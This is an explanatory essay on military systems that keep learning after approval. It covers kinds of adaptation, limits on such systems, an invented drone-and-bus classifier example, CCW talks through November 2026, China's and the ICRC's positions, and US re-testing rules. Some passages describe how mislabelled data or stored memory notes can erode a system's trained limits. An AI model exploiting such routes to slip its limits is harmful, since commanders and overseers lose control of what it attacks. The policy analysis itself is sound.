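# Military AI that keeps learning, and whether limits on it can hold

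## How a military system can keep learning, and what limits are placed on it

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a mathematical model to examples instead of writing out every rule by hand. Armed forces had autonomous weapons long before they had useful machine learning, and they use machine learning for many jobs unrelated to weapons. A particular worry is that an autonomous weapon, or any other military system, that keeps learning after its makers, testers and lawyers have approved it may come to do things that none of them examined.

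States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-backed treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts finished three years of work under the treaty in September 2026. In November its members agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Diplomats, engineers and strategists disagree about weapons that change themselves. Some would rule them out, some would freeze them and re-test every change, some would let them learn inside an enforced boundary, and others would accept rapid change because they think war requires it. The choice among these approaches depends a good deal on what changes inside a system when it learns, and on what kind of limit people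 expect to contain it.

### Which weapons are autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapon systems as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The definition appears in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025. After activation, sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or some other signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalized description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not choose the particular object it will hit, and probably does not know exactly when or where it will strike.

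An autonomous weapon does not need to learn. The ICRC notes that such weapons may, but need not, rely on artificial intelligence, and it counts mines among them. A pressure mine goes off when anything presses on it hard enough, and this mechanism stays the same after soldiers bury it. The ICRC also lists close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, and active protection systems, which intercept rockets aimed at armoured vehicles. Fixed rules about speed, size and direction are enough for both. Militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching who can intervene. They used mines far less carefully, and although mines do not learn, the harm they caused led states to prohibit some and restrict others.

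The CCW experts arrived at a similar description. Sari (2026) quotes the chair's version, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the human operating it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the September session that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers meant it for. He added that a weapon still falls under the description if people name only a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects in that class to engage. If a modern weapon has a learned component, a likely place for it is the software that determines whether an object in front of the sensor belongs to the class.

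Some systems outside the ICRC's definition also learn, such as navigation software and decision-support tools that recommend targets to people. A targeting aid whose recommendations change after the tool is approved raises much the same difficulty, except that a person still decides whether to act on them.

### What a trained model is

A trained model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Software turns an input, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called features. The formula combines the features with the weights to produce an output, such as a score between 0 and 1 for "this is a military truck". In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions for solving the problem. In machine learning, a training process sets the weights using data that should represent the problem well (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022, *Liability Regimes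 in the Age of AI*).

Training repeats one small step. The engineers' program shows the model an example together with the answer it should give (the label), measures how wrong the output was, and works out for every weight whether raising it would make the error larger or smaller, and how steeply. That list of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

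w′ = w − η ∇E(w)

The new weights w′ equal the old weights w minus the step size η (the Greek letter eta) times ∇E(w), the gradient of the error E at the old weights. Practical training uses refinements of this rule and may repeat it millions of times. The designers' intentions affect the weights only through the examples, the labels and the way of measuring error, so a wrong label changes the weights just as a correct one does.

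A frozen model is one whose weights engineers hold fixed after training. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that such a model can still give unpredictable answers in situations that its training data covered poorly, or where training fitted it too closely to its examples. But its faults do not change during use, as they can in a model that keeps learning, so a tester who finds one can expect to find it again under the same conditions.

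### Three ways behaviour can change after approval

A model's output is f(x, w, m), where x is the current sensor input, w is the weights, and m is anything the system has stored from earlier. After approval, a system's response to the same x can change if someone replaces w between missions, if w changes during a mission, or if m changes while w stays the same.

In offline retraining, engineers replace the model's weights between missions. They collect new data, run the learning step on their own computers, and install the result as an update. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe transfer learning, in which a model trained on one set of data gets further training on a smaller, related set. Their example is a vehicle recognizer for self-driving cars that engineers adapt to recognize military aircraft. They warn that weaknesses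 in the original model would probably survive, because the adaptation alters only a small part of the network. Offline retraining gives people a chance to intervene, since they can test the finished version before installing it and compare it with the last one. Even so, the new weights are calculated from data that people chose, and nobody writes the change the way a programmer writes a change to code.

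In online learning, a system keeps training while it is in use. (Fernández Llorca and colleagues call this "continuous learning" and use "self-learning" for systems that find patterns in data without supervision, whether in use or not; other writers mix the two terms.) Two identical copies of a system will then become different if they are used in different surroundings, so a test of one copy is no longer a test of the other. People can check labels in a laboratory, but in the field labels have to come from something quicker, such as an operator's click, a second sensor, the apparent result of a strike, or the model's own more confident guesses. An enemy may try to corrupt any of these. Under some conditions, a model that learns new patterns also suddenly loses what it had learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

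Adaptation through memory is easier to overlook because the weights don't change. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe recurrent models, whose output depends on an internal state as well as on the input, so the same input can produce different results at different times. Similarly, language models, the kind of system behind chat assistants, compute their output from all the text they are given (the context), and developers often add notes that the software saves from one session and loads into the next. If a planning assistant saves a note that vehicles on the north road turned out to be hostile, its advice about that road may differ the next day, but an inspector who compared only the weights would find no change. However, erasing the notes removes their influence, whereas engineers can reliably undo a change to the weights only if they kept a copy of the old ones.

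Performance can also change without any learning, because a sensor wears out or the enemy repaints its trucks. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) groups such cases under "drift", and describes an algorithm designed to learn over time as, in effect, drift from the inside. The paper, several of whose writers are from the US Defense Department's office for digital technology and AI, treats periodic retraining and online learning together because either can leave a fielded system different from the one that testers approved. The comparison is apt for someone who has to certify the system, although an army can choose not to build in learning and has no such control over what the enemy does.

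### Four kinds of limit

People restrict military systems by quite different means, and learning bears on each of them differently.

Physical limits come from the hardware, such as the fuel in the tank, the number of missiles on the rack and the reach of the radar. Learning cannot change these limits directly, but it can change their practical effect, usually by a modest amount. If a drone learns to fly more efficiently and burns 10 per cent less fuel per kilometre, its range grows by about 11 per cent and the area it can reach by about 23 per cent. A planner who had relied on the old range to keep the drone away from a town would have to check whether the town was still out of reach.

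Programmed limits are instructions in ordinary code, outside the learned model: a list of permitted targets, a geofence (a boundary on the map that the system must not cross), a time after which it must stop. They are older than machine learning in weapons. Feldman and colleagues describe how, on ships with the US Navy's Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew prepares a set of behaviour "packages" before each deployment, which the captain can then activate. The CCW experts had the same sort of restriction in mind in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), their working draft of December 2025, where they listed limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. (GGE stands for the group of governmental experts, LAWS for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

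Learning doesn't change the code that enforces a target list, geofence or time limit, as long as the learning process has no permission to write to that code. But the code often gets its facts from a learned model, so learning can change what the limit means in practice. If a target list permits "military trucks", the system can target anything its classifier labels a military truck. A geofence is only as reliable as the system's estimate of its own position, which might come from satellite signals or from a learned model that matches the ground below to a map. The time limit is the most reliable of the three because it needs only a clock.

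A trained limit is a refusal or preference that the model acquired in training. Feldman and colleagues wanted techniques for training models with the right doctrine "baked in", so that a system would act appropriately in settings as different as a peacetime war game and the escort of an enemy envoy. This approach is attractive because nobody can list every such situation in advance. But the limit is stored in the model's weights, so an inspector cannot open a file and read the rule, and further learning can change it. Later training can weaken the limit even when the data has nothing to do with it, and catastrophic forgetting could remove it. Text stored in the system's memory may also bypass the limit by making a forbidden case look like a permitted one.

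Legal limits come from treaties, customary law and a state's own regulations. Learning can change whether a weapon complies with them. The ICRC holds that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires commanders to judge beforehand whether every strike an autonomous weapon might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. It argues that if machine learning can change how the weapon functions after an attack has begun, the user may be unable to foresee its effects, and the weapon may then be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful. Not every state shares this reading.

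In their December 2025 draft, the CCW experts asked states to ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A later draft was firmer. Human Rights Watch's September 2026 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), describes it as requiring assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. Türkiye then said, according to the United Nations transcript, that it understood the paragraph on mission parameters not to rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorized. The experts also dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from their final report after Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN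 Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

### An invented example: the bus

The following case is invented, and simpler than any real weapon would be. A drone patrols a fixed area for a fixed time. Its code permits an attack only on an object to which a classifier gives a score above 0.90 for "military truck". The classifier is logistic, one of the simplest kinds of model. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get a number z, and converts z into a score p between 0 and 1:

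p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or equivalently z = ln(p / (1 − p))

The number z is the natural logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) that the object is a truck. A civilian bus comes into view and scores 0.62, a log-odds of about 0.49. This is below the threshold of 0.90, a log-odds of about 2.20, so the drone holds its fire.

The drone also learns online, and a faulty second sensor labels the bus a military truck. For a logistic classifier with the usual measure of error, the gradient is (p − y)x, where x is the list of features and y is the label, 1 for a truck and 0 for anything else. The learning step therefore adds η(1 − p)x to the weights. When the same bus appears again, its log-odds have risen by η(1 − p) times the squared length of x, that is, the sum of the squares of the features. With a step size of 0.5 and a squared length of 11, the rise is

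0.5 × 0.38 × 11 = 2.09

The log-odds rise from 0.49 to 2.58 and the score from 0.62 to about 0.93, so the bus is now a permitted target. The threshold in the code is still 0.90, and the target list, geofence and clock are as the crew set them. An audit of the programmed limits would find them all intact, even though the drone will now attack a wider range of things.

It may have grown by more than one bus, because the same step moves the score of every object whose features overlap with those of the bus. If an ambulance scored 0.65 before the update and its overlap with the bus (the sum of the products of matching features) is 9, its log-odds rise by 0.5 × 0.38 × 9 = 1.71 and its score rises to about 0.91, even though nobody labelled an ambulance.

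A step size of 0.5 is large and makes the example more dramatic than necessary. At 0.01, the drone would have to meet the same bus with the same wrong label about eighty times before the score passed 0.90. A single error would then have little effect, but a sensor that made the same mistake every time would eventually push the score past 0.90. Online learning is wanted because the same mechanism can also make the drone safer. If the label had been correct, the original step would have cut the bus's score from 0.62 to about 0.05. Whether learning carries real systems past their limits has to be tested by experiment, and some experiments have found learned behaviour that the designers did not expect. A separate monitor that checked only position and time would not have stopped this attack, since it would also have needed its own way to tell a bus from a truck.

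Freezing the classifier would have prevented the update, but a frozen classifier could still misjudge some buses. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a time and then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Its legal status changes, but its appearance stays the same, and perhaps its score does too. For that reason, the ICRC would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

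The invented bus example also shows a problem with a rule about mission parameters. If these are the targets, area, duration and number of attacks that people set before activation, the drone modified none of them, because the permitted target was "military truck" both before and after the update. The rule would cover this case if the target parameter were read more broadly, to include whatever the classifier accepts. Another provision of the December 2025 draft might also cover it, since it called for review of modifications that have a significant impact on how a weapon identifies and selects targets. But the drone made its modification in the air, in a fraction of a second, and a review can't begin until someone knows about the modification.

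## The case that fixed limits will not hold and self-changing weapons should be ruled out

Negotiators write a restriction for the weapons they know about. They decide which of those weapons' uses and effects they want to prevent, then look for wording that every party will accept. This works tolerably well for mines and artillery shells, which do much the same thing twenty years after the signing. But strategists who worry about learning weapons point out that the abilities of a system that keeps learning may change after the signing. Everyone might still be obeying the restriction, but it would no longer prevent what the negotiators meant it to prevent. One possible conclusion is that states should prohibit self-changing weapons altogether instead of trying to limit them.

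### How a restriction falls behind

A little notation makes the worry more precise. Let B(t) be the set of things a weapon can do at time t after the signing, let H be the harmful things that the parties want to prevent, and let R be the things that their restriction forbids. If the negotiators did their work well, R includes every harmful thing the weapon could do on the first day. The gap at a later time is

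G(t) = (H ∩ B(t)) \ R

which means the things that are harmful and possible at time t but that R does not forbid. If the weapon never changes, B(t) stays equal to B(0) and the gap stays empty. If it learns, B(t) may gain members that nobody considered, and a gap may open without anyone breaking the agreement.

The gap need not open, because learning may add nothing harmful, or R may be broad enough to cover whatever it adds, as a rule against attacking civilians is. But a broad rule is hard to turn into something an engineer can build or an inspector can check. A ban on one named tactic is easier to check, but it covers only what its drafters thought of. A list of permitted targets forbids everything not on it, but learning can change what the drone applies each entry to. In the bus example, nobody changed the entry "military truck", but the drone came to apply it to a bus.

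The parties would have to act quickly to amend the restriction as the weapon changes. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can hold up all the others. Its experts spent three years on a set of nonbinding elements, whereas engineers might retrain a classifier in days, and the drone in the example changed its own in a fraction of a second. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said at the November 2026 conference on the treaty that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

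Rivalry makes the problem worse. A government may trust its own engineers to notice when a weapon has changed, but it cannot see whether an opponent's weapon has. If it assumes the worst, it will be tempted to loosen its own limits first, and the opponent can reason the same way.

Banning weapons from learning after activation removes much of the need to forecast, because nobody has to predict what a weapon might learn during a mission. The ICRC points to two precedents for prohibiting a weapon before armies had widely developed it: the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on certain exploding bullets and the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. The comparison with lasers is imperfect, because a blinding laser is hardware with a recognizable purpose, while a software update could switch on learning in a weapon that previously had none.

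It is also hard to define what the ban should cover. A missile that follows a moving target stores the target's recent positions to predict the next one, so its response to the same radar echo depends on what it has stored. By the broadest definition, this is adaptation through memory. A ban on all such adaptation would cover ordinary guided missiles, which its supporters are unlikely to want. They need a definition that separates tracking a target from learning what counts as a target, and the main proposals draw this distinction quite differently.

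### China's five traits

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. China gave five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

1. Lethality: the weapon has a sufficient lethal payload.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
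3. Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution: the weapon learns autonomously by interacting with its environment, and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

"Evolution" closely matches the strategists' worry, and online learning is the clearest example of it. Adaptation through memory might also qualify, since the definition doesn't mention weights. Offline retraining probably doesn't qualify, because engineers carry it out and the weapon does not learn "autonomously".

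The reference to human expectations is harder to apply. China does not specify whose expectations count, or when someone should record them. If a maker announced that a weapon might adapt in almost any way, the weapon could hardly exceed expectations, so the vaguest forecast would give the best protection against the ban. People also find out that a weapon has exceeded their expectations only after it has done so, but they need to know beforehand what a prohibition allows them to build. China seems to have recognized some of these problems, since it encouraged states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution.

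A more serious criticism is that a weapon must have every one of the traits to be banned. China suggested a legal instrument, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers, for weapons "with all of the five characteristics". A manufacturer could escape the ban by removing any one of them, and the easiest to remove is the third, that the weapon cannot be switched off. A learning weapon with a working off switch would be allowed however far its behaviour had drifted from what its testers saw. The drone in the bus example would also be allowed if its crew could recall it, and even if they could not, because it attacks only what it takes for a military truck.

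The fourth trait, killing regardless of target, raises a further doubt. Customary law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and a weapon with this trait is a clear case. China's prohibited class includes only weapons with all five traits, so armies already may not lawfully use any of them. An express treaty could still be useful, since it might cover production and would spare states an argument about customary law. But it would add nothing on learning weapons that still distinguish between targets, though less reliably than when their owners approved them.

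In the same paper, China explained why it defined the class so narrowly. It argued that autonomy at some stages of an attack need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition might undermine both legitimate defence and the peaceful use of the technology. It also thought that broader discussions would bring more disagreement and make any outcome less likely. China still wanted states to regulate the acceptable systems outside this class in tiers, although each country would decide on its own measures.

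The text can also be read more generously. China introduced the five traits with the words "should include but not limited to", and it defined acceptable weapons as those that are always under human control and that people can suspend at any time. A learning weapon that nobody could stop, but that did distinguish between targets, would meet neither description, because it lacks one of the five traits and is not under human control. One could argue that China's scheme rules this weapon out, by giving more weight to the definition of acceptable weapons, or that it doesn't, by giving more weight to the phrase "all of the five". If the paper became the basis for a treaty, negotiators would have to settle that point before the criteria for evolution mattered much.

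### The ICRC's argument from foreseeability

The ICRC starts from the customary rule just mentioned rather than from a list of traits. Under that rule, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The rule concerns whether people can use the weapon lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. A separate rule against indiscriminate attacks can make a particular use of an otherwise lawful weapon unlawful.

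Whether an autonomous weapon hits a lawful target depends on whether its target profile matches the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately its sensors detect what the profile describes, how reliably its software triggers the strike, and how accurate the strike is. If the user cannot understand, predict or explain the result, the ICRC regards using the weapon as equivalent to firing blind. It applies the same reasoning to the lawyers who review the weapon before its use.

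If a weapon keeps learning after an attack has begun, what its user knew about it at activation may no longer be correct when it strikes. The ICRC therefore considers that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, and it wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose design prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects.

Whether a weapon's learning changes its functioning during an attack depends on when the attack begins. The ICRC holds that it begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. Suppose a drone circles for six hours before it fires. On the ICRC's view, anything it learns in those six hours changes its functioning during the attack. If the attack began only when the drone selected a target, its owner could say that nearly all of the learning came before the attack. The ICRC's reading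 seems better here, because the person who has to judge whether the strike will be lawful does so at activation and cannot revise that judgement later.

This argument applies to online learning and adaptation through memory, since both can change what a weapon does after activation. It is weaker against offline retraining, because a weapon that engineers retrain before activation need not change during the attack. The ICRC would still object if nobody could understand the retrained version.

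The ICRC words its conclusion carefully, writing in its summary that such learning "potentially" makes weapons indiscriminate. It uses the stronger word "likely" after a passage about swarms, whose members may together behave in ways that none of them does alone. The ICRC argues that for swarms, a commander could have no more than a probability distribution based on the conditions planners had anticipated, and it finds it difficult to accept that this would be enough.

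Conventional weapons can be unpredictable too, but the probabilities for a learning weapon may go out of date during the mission. At the November conference the ICRC contrasted autonomous weapons with a bullet, which has a distinct and predictable path. Artillery is a harder comparison, because gunners do not know exactly where a shell will land and also rely on probabilities. They can, however, measure the spread of their shells in advance, because the gun they fire tomorrow is practically the gun they tested. Testers can measure a learning weapon's error rate too, but the weapon may have changed by the time it fires.

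This reply supports a narrower ban than the one some strategists want. If engineers could show that a weapon's effects would stay within known bounds whatever it learned, the user might foresee those effects well enough without knowing every change inside the weapon. The ICRC's proposal leaves room for this because it would prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" predict, but would not prohibit learning as such. The disagreement would then be about whether anyone can show this for a weapon that chooses its own targets. Some states accept the ICRC's starting point but conclude that existing law is already sufficient.

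### The clause on mission parameters

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems tried to deal with learning directly in its December 2025 draft. In paragraph 7C of Box III, it asked states to ensure that a system could not "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This was one of several measures that states "should" use to secure human judgement and control, so it was a recommendation about design. The draft recorded only provisional agreement.

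The clause concerns modifications "by the system", so it does not cover offline retraining in which engineers install the new weights. The draft's separate provision on reviewing modifications covered that case. The line is less clear if the retraining is automatic, as with a drone that returns to base each evening, trains overnight on the day's recordings and installs the result itself. No person intervenes, but this is hardly learning in real time. The clause probably still applies, because the word "including" makes real-time learning only one example of a forbidden modification. For the same reason, it would cover a system that changed its own target list because of a saved note, even if its weights stayed the same.

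The term "mission parameters" is a bigger difficulty because the draft did not define it. The closest it came was the preceding sub-paragraph, which covered types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. As the bus example showed, a drone can learn to attack buses without modifying anything its crew entered under those headings. If the target parameter instead includes whatever the classifier accepts, every online update modifies it at least slightly, and whether the system has broken the limit depends entirely on what "significantly" means.

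Whether a change is significant depends on which earlier version it is measured against. At the smaller step size of 0.01, the first of the eighty or so wrong labels would raise the bus's score from 0.62 to about 0.63, and each later one would raise it by less. An inspector who compared each version with the one before would find eighty insignificant changes, while one who compared the last version with the one that people had approved would find that a civilian bus had become a permitted target. The draft did not specify which comparison to make. Requiring comparison with the approved version is clearly safer and would have added only a few words.

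The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. Suppose that a classifier wrongly accepts 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, and that learning raises the rate to 3 in 1,000. A tester might well call the difference slight. But if 2,000 civilian vehicles pass the sensor during a patrol, the expected number wrongly accepted rises from two to six.

The words "without human intervention" are also weak because they set no minimum for what the operator must know about a change. If the system displayed a message that an update was ready and a tired operator pressed "accept", a human would have intervened. The draft's other paragraphs called for judgement suited to the context, which ought to exclude approval by reflex.

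A separate paragraph of the December draft came closer to ruling such weapons out. It would prohibit states from using a lethal autonomous weapon if they could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. This is a shorter version of the ICRC's idea, and it applies however a weapon's behaviour might change. But the prohibition depended on "the circumstances of their use", so the same learning weapon might be forbidden in a town and allowed at sea.

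### What became of the clause in September 2026

The experts reworked the draft in the last week of their mandate. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair told delegations that he had used the word "material" throughout the text because terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. He mentioned the change while discussing a sub-paragraph, probably the one on mission parameters, and described the other edits there as mainly stylistic.

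The United Kingdom had asked for the word "material" in the separate paragraph on reviewing modified weapons. Its delegate said, according to the United Nations transcript of an earlier meeting that week, that people who carry out legal reviews are more familiar with a standard of materiality. Mozambique also thought the word clearer, and Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about "substantial". The new word is an improvement because a change is material if it would matter to the reviewer's judgement. A small shift in an error rate could therefore be material, while a large improvement in fuel economy might not be. However, the word does not settle the baseline, and a person still has to make the judgement. The British proposal to review modified weapons suits an update that can be checked before it is installed, but there is no reviewer to consult when a weapon changes in flight.

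The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The United Nations (2026) transcript of a later preparatory meeting also describes the adoption as by consensus. A clause on mission parameters seems to have survived. Before the adoption, Türkiye recorded its understanding of the clause, which it called "paragraph 36D". Its statement does not show the exact wording or whether the clause still mentioned machine learning.

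Türkiye also insisted that the elements created no new legal obligations, and that the references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing law. On that understanding, the clause at most describes good practice.

For anyone who wants to rule out self-changing weapons, one important change was the chair's removal of a paragraph from the December version. Under that paragraph, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. The chair explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, and that "should" might weaken obligations states already had. Austria, Brazil and New Zealand were among those who regretted the loss. Ukraine had asked earlier whether the paragraph was meant to resemble the absolute prohibitions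 in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Without it, the text mainly covers use, so a state could build and store weapons with learning software without conflicting with the text. In a crisis, its opponents would have to guess whether it meant to switch the learning on.

The other change was to the wording on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The revised draft of 3 September kept most of these terms. The United Nations transcript of that day's discussion shows Peru welcoming the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability, and Chile regretting that explainability no longer had the same standing. Human Rights Watch reported after the session that the final report, which the experts adopted on 4 September, no longer referred to any of the four. The ICRC's August working paper had treated these requirements as the practical counterpart of the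 ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. Delegations had disagreed about how much predictability to require. Australia wanted a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough for a person to judge whether its effects would be lawful. The United Kingdom pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms without distinct legal meanings, and suggested "sufficiently predictable". Such a qualifier would have left a threshold to argue about. If the final report is as Human Rights Watch describes it, there is no agreed way to tell which weapons fall under the prohibition.

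China told the meeting on 3 September that it had made concessions but that some of its concerns remained unanswered, according to the United Nations transcript. It did not name those concerns in that statement, and it did not block the report.

### The November conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. A month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a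 call to negotiate, according to Anews.

They did not get it. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed on "develop" instead, its president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. (The Los Angeles Times gives the agreed word as "elaborate".) Around 100 countries backed the move, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

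The experts now have two years to produce an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. According to the conference president, the work should clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. Self-changing weapons could fall into either group. If the experts take the full two years, they will not finish before late 2028. A binding protocol would then apply only to the states that joined it.

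## The case for freezing systems and re-testing every change

A state that worries about weapons that change themselves can act without a treaty. Its engineers can train models as much as they like in the laboratory, as long as the state fields only frozen models and tests each new version before installing it.

The argument for freezing a system and re-testing every change is that a test is evidence only about the version tested. If the weapon in the field has the same weights as the one on the test range, the results apply to every copy until the next update. If a new version turns out to be worse, the army can reinstall the old one. The drawback is that a frozen weapon cannot learn to ignore an enemy's new decoy until engineers have collected examples and retrained the model.

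### What the Pentagon requires after a change

US policy comes close to this approach without using the word "freeze". The main text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not forbid learning in use, and its rules on changes do not mention machine learning.

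Those rules apply once a weapon has passed its initial operational test, a trial under realistic conditions. Any later change must undergo "appropriate" testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers check the software, using simulation where they can, and look for new "operating states". Each new or revised state gets its own additional tests. If the change affects how the system moves between states, the whole weapon may have to repeat its operational tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, decides how much testing each change needs.

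According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, a weapon would have to be tested again if its operating state changed "due to machine learning". Whether this interpretation is right depends on what counts as an operating state, which the directive defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". This could mean only modes such as searching, tracking and attacking, which did not change when the drone in the bus example learned to attack buses. It could also include the list of weights, which is itself such a vector, so that every learning step produces a new state. The drone would need re-testing under either reading, because the directive also requires testing after "any further changes to the system", and the weights are surely part of the system.

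Nobody can re-test a weapon that changes in flight, so in practice the duty to re-test pushes designers towards frozen models. A manufacturer might still argue that the Pentagon approved learning as one of the weapon's functions, so a weapon that learns is working as designed and has not changed. The directive does not clearly rule out this argument. The argument would be more convincing if the manufacturer had tested the learning process itself over many simulated missions, including some in which an enemy fed it false data.

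A frozen weapon can still be kept up to date. The Department of Defense requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. Before fielding, senior officials must also verify that engineers could correct unintended behaviour in time. These requirements suggest frequent offline retraining, with a test before each installation. But an urgent correction is also a change that needs testing, and the faster engineers have to install it, the less time they have to test it.

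On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year afterwards (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so this section discusses the 2023 text. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of Defense must by law notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons for it.

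Some senators want to make the review process harder to alter. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the existing reviews into law, specify criteria for testing, and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Each recorded failure could become a test that later versions of a weapon have to pass. The corresponding House committee's draft left more to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting the operational test office's funds by two-thirds. If that office lacks the staff to direct the testing, a rule that every change needs appropriate testing will have little effect.

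### Which changes go back to senior officials

Most autonomous weapons that can attack people, or that operate without supervision, also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, intended missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon.

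Under this wording, the Department of Defense compares a modified weapon with the previously approved version, whereas the CCW clause on machine learning left open which earlier version to use. If eighty small updates led the weapon to classify a bus as a permitted target, an official following the directive would have to consider all eighty together.

But the list of triggers doesn't cover learning well. Three of the five are things people intend, and a fourth is something they expect. In the bus example, nobody's intentions changed. Only the first trigger, the system's algorithms, describes the weapon itself. A programme manager could say that the algorithm was the same and only the numbers in it had changed. This would be a poor reading, since those numbers contain everything a model has learned, but a revised directive could easily rule it out by adding the words "or observed behaviour".

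Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but a recent law requires that Congress be notified. The duty to re-test after a change is in a different part of the directive, so neither the exemptions nor the waiver removes it.

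The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. A planning assistant that recommends targets therefore seems to fall outside the directive, even if an update changes whom the assistant recommends attacking. The White House memorandum partly fills this gap because it covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt. It instructs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An army would then know when a supplier replaced the model behind its planning assistant. The memorandum's wording fits changes made by suppliers and enemies better than changes that a system makes to itself.

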